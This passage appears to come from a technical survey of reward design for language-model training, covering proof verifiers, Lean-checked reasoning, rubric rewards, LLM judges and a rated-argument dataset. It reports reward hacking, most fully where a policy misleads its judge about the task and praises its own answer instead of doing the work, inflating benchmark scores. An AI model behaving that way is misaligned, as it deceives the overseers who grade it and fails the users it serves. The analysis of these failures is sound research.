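The last row has a rating of 1 because the instructions for the second check cover only the faults claimed in an analysis. An analysis with no claimed faults counts as reasonable even when the proof is obviously wrong. The second check catches invented faults, but only the score term penalises missed ones. A verifier that finds only one of a proof's three fatal errors can still earn the full reward.

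With the second check, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. The same model supplied both the ratings and the reward, so some of this rise could come from analyses that suit that model rather than from better criticism.

### Rewarding a proof and an honest assessment of it

The trained verifier then supplies the reward for a proof generator. A generator can improve a proof when someone else points out its faults, but Shao and colleagues found that it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made it write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

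reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

assessment score = (1 − |self-assigned score − verifier's score|) × rating of the assessment

The verifier scores the proof, and the same kind of second check as before produces the rating. The generator's prompt includes the scoring rules, so the generator can look for faults and fix them before it finalizes the proof.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
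|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented fault | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0.00 |

A better proof always earns a higher reward than a worse one, and for any given proof, an accurate self-assessment earns more than a false claim of success. On problems the generator never solves, only the self-assessment part of the reward varies, and GRPO's rescaling gives it full influence despite its small weight. From these problems, the generator learns to report failure but not how to make progress.

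The generator could also learn to give up. An empty proof that it correctly labels as empty would earn the same 0.24 as a serious but failed attempt whose errors it correctly identifies, and the empty proof is much easier to assess accurately. The contest results suggest that the generator did not regularly do this, presumably because it solved enough problems for real attempts to earn more on average.

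### Labelling harder proofs

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and experts take longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that people can confirm a fault more easily than they can find one, and that running the verifier many times raises the chance that at least one run finds it. They turned this into an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
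2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the second check runs several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most runs confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given to the proof, that score becomes its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the second check, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to human experts or is left out.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement.

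Repeating the analysis helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting an error and the chances are independent, 64 analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, no number of analyses will reveal it. The proof then gets the label 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the error. Occasional expert checks are the only safeguard in this design against errors of this kind.

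### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the final model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, using the faults reported in the analyses, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the best proof for each problem.

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points | Experts |
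| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another, 73.8% | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, 118 points out of 120 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | The model's own verifier |
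| Olympiad shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Proofs improved with repeated revision | The model's own verifier |

The two olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These results are strong because people read the proofs and the problems were hard. However, they came from the model combined with a very large search, and the paper doesn't separate what the search added from what the training added. It also reports no run without the self-assessment reward.

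The last two rows are weaker evidence. Unlike its competitors, DeepSeek's generator was trained to get high scores from a verifier of this kind, so some of its lead on the league problems could come from writing proofs in a style that the verifier scores highly.

### Proof checking in 2026

Later work shows how hard it is to get a reliable verifier. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems and had experts with doctoral training identify the errors. They distinguished fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. They then asked current models to check the same proofs.

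| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Three of these models accepted more than half of the invalid proofs. Even the two best often rejected a proof without correctly explaining why, the failure that DeepSeek's second check targets. The test overstates the usual error rate because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier gave inconsistent verdicts. But a generator in training also tends to produce such borderline proofs, and it can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts them.

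Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the verifier to reject nearly everything, so they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections. The reward again came from a second model that judged the verifier's analysis, but this one could compare the analysis with the experts' list of errors, so it could penalise missed errors as well as invented ones. The second model, gpt-oss-120b, is poor at finding errors unaided but agreed with experts 96.7% of the time when it had their analysis.

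The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If a single check catches a subtle error 30% of the time, and the checks are independent, eight will catch it 94% of the time. Repeated checking also rejects more valid proofs. If a single check wrongly rejects 5% of them, eight independent checks will reject about a third. The system outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out set of proofs. Kong and colleagues used it to grade models rather than to train a prover, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

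### Checking the proof by program

A proof assistant removes the need for a learned judge. In the proof language Lean, for example, each step must follow from stated premises by fixed rules, and a program checks that it does. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to reward reasoning about everyday statements. Each problem has premises and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim is true, false or unknown.

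A language model first translates the premises and the claim into Lean. The model being trained then writes three short passages, considering in turn whether the premises prove the claim, prove its opposite, or prove neither. Each passage opens with a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" and a brief explanation. In the first two, the model can then add a Lean proof. It gives its final answer after all three passages.

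The whole response earns a reward for a right answer in the right format. Each passage also earns its own reward for a correct verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts (in the first two passages), and for consistency between its verdict, its proof and the final answer. Suppose the claim is true and the final answer is "true". The first passage could then earn:

| Verdict and proof in the first passage | Verdict | Proof | Consistency |
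|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported", and Lean accepts the proof | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Supported", but Lean rejects the proof | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsupported", with no proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer-only reward would be the same in all three rows. Under this method, the second row, a correct verdict without support, loses two of its three rewards. The method also compares each passage only with passages of the same type in other responses, and applies the resulting advantage only to that passage's words. Average accuracy was 93.7% with this approach, 90.8% when Chen and colleagues spread the advantages over the whole response, and 72.8% when they swapped the advantages of the first two passages.

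At test time, the model can also use Lean's error messages to repair a rejected proof, up to three times. The complete system raised average accuracy on six sets of logic problems from 90.0% to 96.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 76.7% to 90.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 56.5% to 67.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It beat the best competing method by 1.8, 6.4 and 5.0 points respectively.

Much of the improvement did not come from the new rewards, as the tests on Qwen3-8B show:

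| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7 |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0 |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.9 |
| Translated, trained with answer and format rewards | 92.7 |
| Translated, trained with passage rewards added | 93.7 |
| Translated, with repairs but no training | 92.6 |
| Complete system | 96.5 |

The largest gain came from giving the model the problem in Lean. Random rewards then produced over two thirds of the improvement that answer and format rewards did, so little of that improvement can have come from what the rewards measured. The passage rewards added about one more point. Without repairs, the trained model scored below LogicReward, an earlier method that also uses a theorem prover to help reward steps and reached 94.7% on the same problems.

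The test problems were also unusually well suited to Lean. Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if its translation passed Lean's checks, and kept a true-or-false claim only if Lean had accepted a proof of the right answer. This excluded problems that don't translate well into Lean, which probably include many real arguments.

Lean checks the formal proof but not the explanation in ordinary language, so a passage can earn full marks with a confused explanation if its proof is valid. Lean also doesn't check whether the translation matches the problem. In the pens problem, if the translation left out a £1 discount on orders of ten or more pens, Lean would accept a proof that Ana's change is £2, although she should get £3. An "unknown" answer has no proof to check, because failing to prove either a claim or its opposite doesn't show that neither can be proved.

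### Arguments without agreed standards

All these methods rely on agreement about what counts as a valid argument. Mathematicians rarely dispute whether a cited theorem's conditions hold, so experts can label proofs and a model can learn from the labels. In Lean the standard is exact. But validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. One of Chen and colleagues' examples includes the premises that anyone who appreciates culture travels extensively and that anyone who travels extensively becomes experienced. Both premises are false, but Lean correctly accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from them.

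Disputes over practical arguments are often entirely about the premises. Suppose a response contains the argument that closing a city's main street to cars would reduce traffic there, that the city should do whatever reduces traffic there, and that it should therefore close the street. The argument is valid and would pass any of these checkers that took its premises as given, but almost anyone who disagreed with it would reject the second premise.

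Missing considerations are just as hard to catch. In deductive logic, adding a premise can never undo a proof, because whatever followed from the original premises still follows. But new facts can defeat a practical argument. A good case for closing the street can collapse once someone points out that ambulances depend on it. A checker that tests only whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises doesn't check for such omissions.

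Parts of the approach could still be useful. Shao and colleagues' second check needs only a way to tell whether a claimed fault exists, which is possible for some faults in an essay, such as a misquoted traffic figure or a conclusion that contradicts an earlier paragraph. But two careful experts might disagree about whether an essay gives shopkeepers too little weight. If one expert's view became the label, the verifier would learn that expert's priorities as though they were rules of proof, and the generator would be rewarded for predicting the expert's opinion instead of for assessing itself accurately.

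## Language models as judges of open-ended answers

Developers often use a language model to grade responses to questions with no agreed standard, such as whether a city should close its main street to cars. This LLM judge reads the prompt, the response and some instructions in ordinary language, then gives a score, which becomes the policy's reward. It doesn't need a reference answer, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions.

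Developers commonly improve on this by letting the judge reason in writing before it scores, or by giving it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach and trained judges by reinforcement learning on comparisons with known verdicts. The judges learned to list their own criteria, write a reference answer to compare with, and recheck whether the responses were correct.

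### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the second approach to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 medical or 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each prompt, with a reference answer to guide them. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response met each criterion:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

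Here *c* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose a response does the calculation correctly and recommends all 780 units at once:

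| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the acidity is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
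| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | No |

The response earns 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32. If the judge gives credit for the half-met criterion, the response earns 0.45, even though following its advice could harm the patient. A rubric's wording also matters. The paper says pitfalls are phrased positively, but the published version of the last criterion describes the mistake itself, so a judge that applied it literally would reward the mistake.

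In a second version, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that scored responses without a rubric or reference answer, it raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts compared several sources of reward:

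| Judge's guidance | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. The weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by 0.3 points in this table, although Gunjal and colleagues claim it was clearly better. Differences of about a point may not mean much, because what seems to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this table and 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

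The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in training could have benefited from them again in the test. The GPQA Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to make sense on its own, so that a judge can check it separately. This makes grading easier, but a weighted sum of the results rewards connections only if a criterion covers them. For the city street question, a rubric might include ambulance access, shop revenue and air quality. A response that gave each a separate paragraph would get full marks without explaining how the three trade off, just as a list of perspectives can get a full coverage reward.

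A criterion could instead require the response to explain how the need for ambulance access limits the kind of closure the city can choose. But whoever writes the rubric must think of that connection in advance, and a response that makes a better one gets no extra credit. A judge that gives one overall score can take such connections into account, but it may not.

Rubrics can also target individual steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise spurious steps an answer-only reward would accept, such as the subtraction in Response 3 to the pens problem.

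Policies can exploit both the judge and the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific prompts, then had three leading models from different families regrade the responses. When the training judges were weak, large gains in reward did not carry over to the panel's scores. The weak judges gave credit for half-met criteria, treated implied content as stated, and accepted text that was only loosely on topic.

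Stronger judges reduced this problem but didn't fix gaps in the rubrics. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the original model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria each time and grading every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This makes it harder for a policy to specialise in a fixed list, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the rubric.

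### Testing judges by training on them

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such tests predict what happens when a policy trains on the judge's scores. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge, and treated its scores as a stand-in for true quality. It rated responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to give the same scores.

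The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on this reward:

judge's reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² ÷ 81

The largest possible error is 9 points, so dividing the squared error by 81 keeps the reward for any valid score between 0 and 1. A judge that is 3 points off gets a reward of 0.89, and one that gives no valid score gets −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning and give a score in the right format.

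Next, the researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Judges that give whole-number scores often give several responses the same score, so the researchers used the expected score as the reward. For instance, if a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. They didn't use the reference judge to train the policies, but they used it to score each policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts at different stages of training.

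They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the trained judges and the reference judge on a separate set of 738 responses. Scores are multiplied by 100 here, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | How the reference judge scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores rose, then fell |
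| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Much the same |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high by the end |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high by the end |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Lower still, with more reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking to no reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking to no reasoning |

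Agreement predicted the outcome poorly. Three judges had agreement scores of about 86, but one produced policies that the reference judge rated very highly, another produced weaker policies, and the third led to reward hacking.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. The penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent it at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

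The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and these rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still lost favour with the reference judge.

### High scores for deceptive answers

The reasoning judges had not solved the problem, although they first seemed to. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same deception throughout. The policy wrote text that misled the judge about what the task required and claimed that its own response was good, instead of doing what the user had asked.

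The policies' scores from the reference judge had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had learned a strategy that worked. The judge's instructions already required very low scores for responses designed to get high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this deception, but the reference judge still did not detect it.

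The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts.

Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, also misled the judge about what the user had asked for. After an adjustment for style, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the adjustment lowered the scores but did not expose the deception.

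Policies based on the other two models scored lower on Arena-Hard. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, so their results don't show whether a judge from another company would have overrated the responses. Newer judges may not overrate these particular responses, but a policy trained against those judges could learn to produce others that they do overrate.

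Reasoning judges led to this outcome, while non-reasoning judges did not. Liu and colleagues stress that access to the reference judge's reasoning made the trained judges effective. The same evidence suggests a less favourable explanation: by imitating that reasoning, the smaller judges may have copied the reference judge's weaknesses, so both overrated the same responses. Judges trained without the imitation stage had weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share, so the reference judge's scores fell and revealed the reward hacking. On this view, a policy's high score from the reference judge is partly a sign that the two judges make the same mistakes.

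### Why a fixed test is not enough

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias can vary from response to response. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any bias that all responses in the group share equally. The danger is responses with unusually high bias, which may be too rare to affect a fixed test.

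Suppose a judge scores eight responses to a prompt. Seven are honest and have a true quality of 5, which the judge scores correctly. The eighth has a true quality of 2 but contains a deception that adds 6 points to its score, so it gets an 8. GRPO then gives the deceptive response an advantage of about 2.65 and each honest one about −0.38, so later groups will probably contain more deceptive responses. A test set without any such responses would not reveal this problem, however large it was.

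Agreement on a fixed test measures a judge's typical error on existing responses, whereas reinforcement learning searches for new responses that the judge greatly overrates. A better test score may rule out obvious weaknesses, but it does not limit how much the judge could overrate responses produced during training.

A simpler grading task shows the same problem. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are complex expressions such as matrices. They tried three verifiers, each of which compared the model's answers with reference answers.

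| Verifier | Agreement with people (%) | Policy's average score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 6.0 | 16.3 |
| A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters | 82.7 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 31.8 |

The policy scored 13.3% before training. Training with the verifier that agreed with people 82.7% of the time lowered that score, while training with the rule-based program raised it slightly. The agreement test exaggerates the program's weakness because it consists of 168 answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed. Still, the test ranked the two verifiers in the opposite order from their training results. On another set of problems, mostly with simple numerical answers, the choice of verifier made little difference.

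Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do a lot of damage. The type of error probably matters as well as the number of errors. About one in six answers that the specialised model accepted on the test was wrong, and a policy can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that a verifier accepts. The researchers did not check whether this caused the decline.

A more relevant test would look for errors that training is likely to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known forms of reward hacking a policy will adopt when trained against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before training. This screening covers only known weaknesses, so developers would still need to read the policy's responses during training.

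### A judge trained on the policy's own responses

Aggarwal and colleagues also present more favourable evidence for reasoning judges. Their method, RLLM, samples responses from the policy before training it. A stronger model or a verifier labels these responses, and the judge learns to reproduce the labels through reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The judge's scores then serve as the policy's reward.

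Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* uses a judge with 32 billion parameters to train a policy with 1.7 billion in its main experiments. With this method, called RLLM, the policy did better on maths tests than when it was trained with a scalar reward model (the Llama version of Skywork V2) or with Math-Verify. The largest gains came from training on problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. On open-ended requests, RLLM matched or beat the scalar reward model.

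The source of the judge's training responses mattered. The researchers trained two more judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model, one on responses from a weaker Llama model and one on responses from a stronger Qwen model. Both became more accurate on test responses like those they had trained on, but neither improved the policy further, so a fixed test was again misleading.

The judge also had to be stronger than the policy. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge for a policy of the same size worked no better than prompting the judge, while training the larger judge raised its accuracy by 10 points.

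Both research teams worked at Meta and published in March 2026, but their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues (RLLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of judges | 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Mainly 32 billion |
| Size of policies | 4 to 8 billion | Mainly 1.7 billion |
| Responses used to train the judge | From other models | From the policy before training |
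| Tests with known answers | None reported | Maths and physics |
| Judges in open-ended tests | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |

A smaller policy probably has more difficulty finding responses that deceive a stronger judge. Training the judge on the policy's own responses should also reduce the judge's errors early on, while the policy's writing has changed little. But the deceptive responses that Liu and colleagues found became effective only after hundreds of steps, and the untrained policy would rarely, if ever, have produced them. Developers could retrain the judge on newer responses, but if they took the labels from a model like gpt-oss-120b, which scored the deceptive responses highly, the new judge would learn to score them highly too.

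RLLM's maths tests compare the policy's answers with known ones, so a response that only deceives the judge would fail. The improvement in maths is therefore good evidence that the policy learned something useful from the judge's scores.

The open-ended tests are much weaker evidence. One was Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4.1, the same combination that gave an 8-billion-parameter model a near-record score for deceptive responses. Meta also reports length-adjusted results, but adjusting for length would not detect deception. Nothing in these results suggests that RLLM's policies deceived their judges, but a high win rate cannot rule that out, and the maths scores don't show how a policy behaves on requests without fixed answers.

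The same limitation applies to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, which gives the judge a high-quality reference answer for comparison. Its method brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, both of which also rely on model judges.

Using judges from several developers would make a shared blind spot less likely. Liu and colleagues suggest combining judges, updating their instructions, and training them on deceptive responses. Human review is also imperfect, because training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. In this case, though, anyone who read the responses could see that the policy had not done the task. Developers can also train a judge on experts' ratings of arguments instead of another model's scores. This avoids copying that model's blind spots, but a policy trained against the new judge can still learn to exploit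 that judge's weaknesses.

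## Judging arguments in philosophy and strategy

Developers can train a judge on experts' ratings only if the experts broadly agree, and on many questions they don't. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about whether utilitarianism is right and have no accepted method for settling it. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), built by a team at Redwood Research, avoids this problem by having experts rate particular arguments instead of conclusions. It covers what the team calls conceptual questions, on which people make progress mainly by considering arguments. These include much of philosophy and much of the strategy for managing advanced AI.

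### Rating an objection instead of a conclusion

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a defence of utilitarianism. One objection is that the theory has problems when the amounts of good at stake are infinite. Supporters and opponents can agree that this is a sensible objection to a general defence, but nearly irrelevant to a defence that covers only finite cases, without agreeing on whether utilitarianism is true.

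*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques of them. Some critiques have more than one rater, so there are 2,140 ratings. Each rating scores a critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria.

One position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It runs as follows. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Critique A is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This fails, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Critique B is that the premise that all her beliefs are true is implicitly a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

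The table gives the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater, and those that the model Claude Opus 4 gave Critique A.

| Criterion | What it measures | Critique A | Critique B | Claude Opus 4 on Critique A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
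| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both critiques are clear and open with the same sentence, so style gives little help in telling them apart.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much of the position a critique refutes. An example in the rubric can be applied to whether a city should close its main street to cars. Suppose someone argues that the closure is worthwhile if it reduces either accidents or pollution, and gives each an independent 50% chance, so the chance of at least one is 75%. A critique that completely refutes the claim about accidents has a strength of 1, but its centrality is only about 1/3 because it lowers the overall chance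 by a third, from 75% to 50%.

This comes closer to weighing considerations than a coverage reward or a typical checklist does, because the score depends on how much a point matters to the argument it attacks. But each rating covers one critique of one position, so no rater scores a response that weighs several considerations against one another and reaches a verdict.

### How far the experts agree

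To test how closely raters agree, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate 52 critiques. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours and revised their ratings where an argument persuaded them. Their first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, using a weighted average of the differences across the criteria, and their final ratings differed by about 0.06. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

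Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that only active interference by others can make a person less free. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that both are equally unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison. Rating arguments therefore reduces the influence of personal views but doesn't remove it.

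Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a judge trained on the dataset mostly learns one expert's judgment. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well by picking up on differences in style between these groups.

### Scoring models on LMCA

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the main LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Human ratings are noisy, so the dataset's creators expect even an ideal judge to score about 85.

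Training experiments have used a different measure, weighted pairwise ranking error, which is averaged over every pair of critiques of the same position. A pair adds nothing to the error if the model ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the pair adds the difference between the expert's ratings, and if the model rates them equally, it adds half that difference. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model reverses the last two. Its error is (0 + 0 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.10. Raising or lowering all of a model's ratings by the same amount does not change the error.

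LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A further 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. The other 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index.

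The best models were close to the ceiling on DTBench but well below it on LMCA and ACCoRD. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027.

### Training a judge to predict one digit

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve an existing model, Qwen 3.6-27B, by fine-tuning it on the experts' ratings.

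Judges usually reason in writing before they rate a critique, but the dataset contains few written explanations that could serve as examples. The researchers instead prompted the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning, and used the probability of each digit to calculate an expected value as the rating. This method gives the same rating every time and requires one prediction. Before training, the model's ranking error was 0.108 with this method and 0.100 with written reasoning. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

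Training only on the expected value would have a flaw. A model could match a middling rating by splitting its probability between two extremes, without treating the critique as middling at all. The researchers therefore trained the model towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A standard way to write this is:

target for digit *d* = exp(−(*d* − μ)² ÷ 2*s*²) ÷ *Z*

loss = −Σ target for digit *d* × log(model's probability for digit *d*)

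Here μ is the expert's rating on the digit scale, *s* is the width of the curve, and *Z* makes the ten targets add up to 1. Suppose the rating corresponds to the digit 3 and *s* is 1, values chosen here for illustration. The target is then about 0.40 for 3, 0.24 for 2 and 4, 0.05 for 1 and 5, and close to 0 for the rest. With natural logarithms, five possible predictions have these losses:

| Model's prediction | Expected digit | Loss |
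|---|---|---|
| The same bell curve, centred on 3 | 3.0 | 1.42 |
| A bell curve of the same width, centred on 4 | 4.0 | 1.92 |
| 10% for every digit | 4.5 | 2.30 |
| 63% for 0, 29% for 9 and 1% for each other digit | 3.0 | 4.59 |
| A bell curve of the same width, centred on 7 | 7.0 | 9.41 |

The split prediction has exactly the right expected value but a high loss. The loss is small when a prediction is off by one digit, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain, but large when a prediction is confident and far off.

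The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained on each training set for three passes. Error on the test critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which reasoned in writing and rated each critique three times. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three passes were too few for the model to fit even its training ratings well. The researchers therefore trained again on one of the five splits for twelve passes, setting aside a quarter of the training positions for validation:

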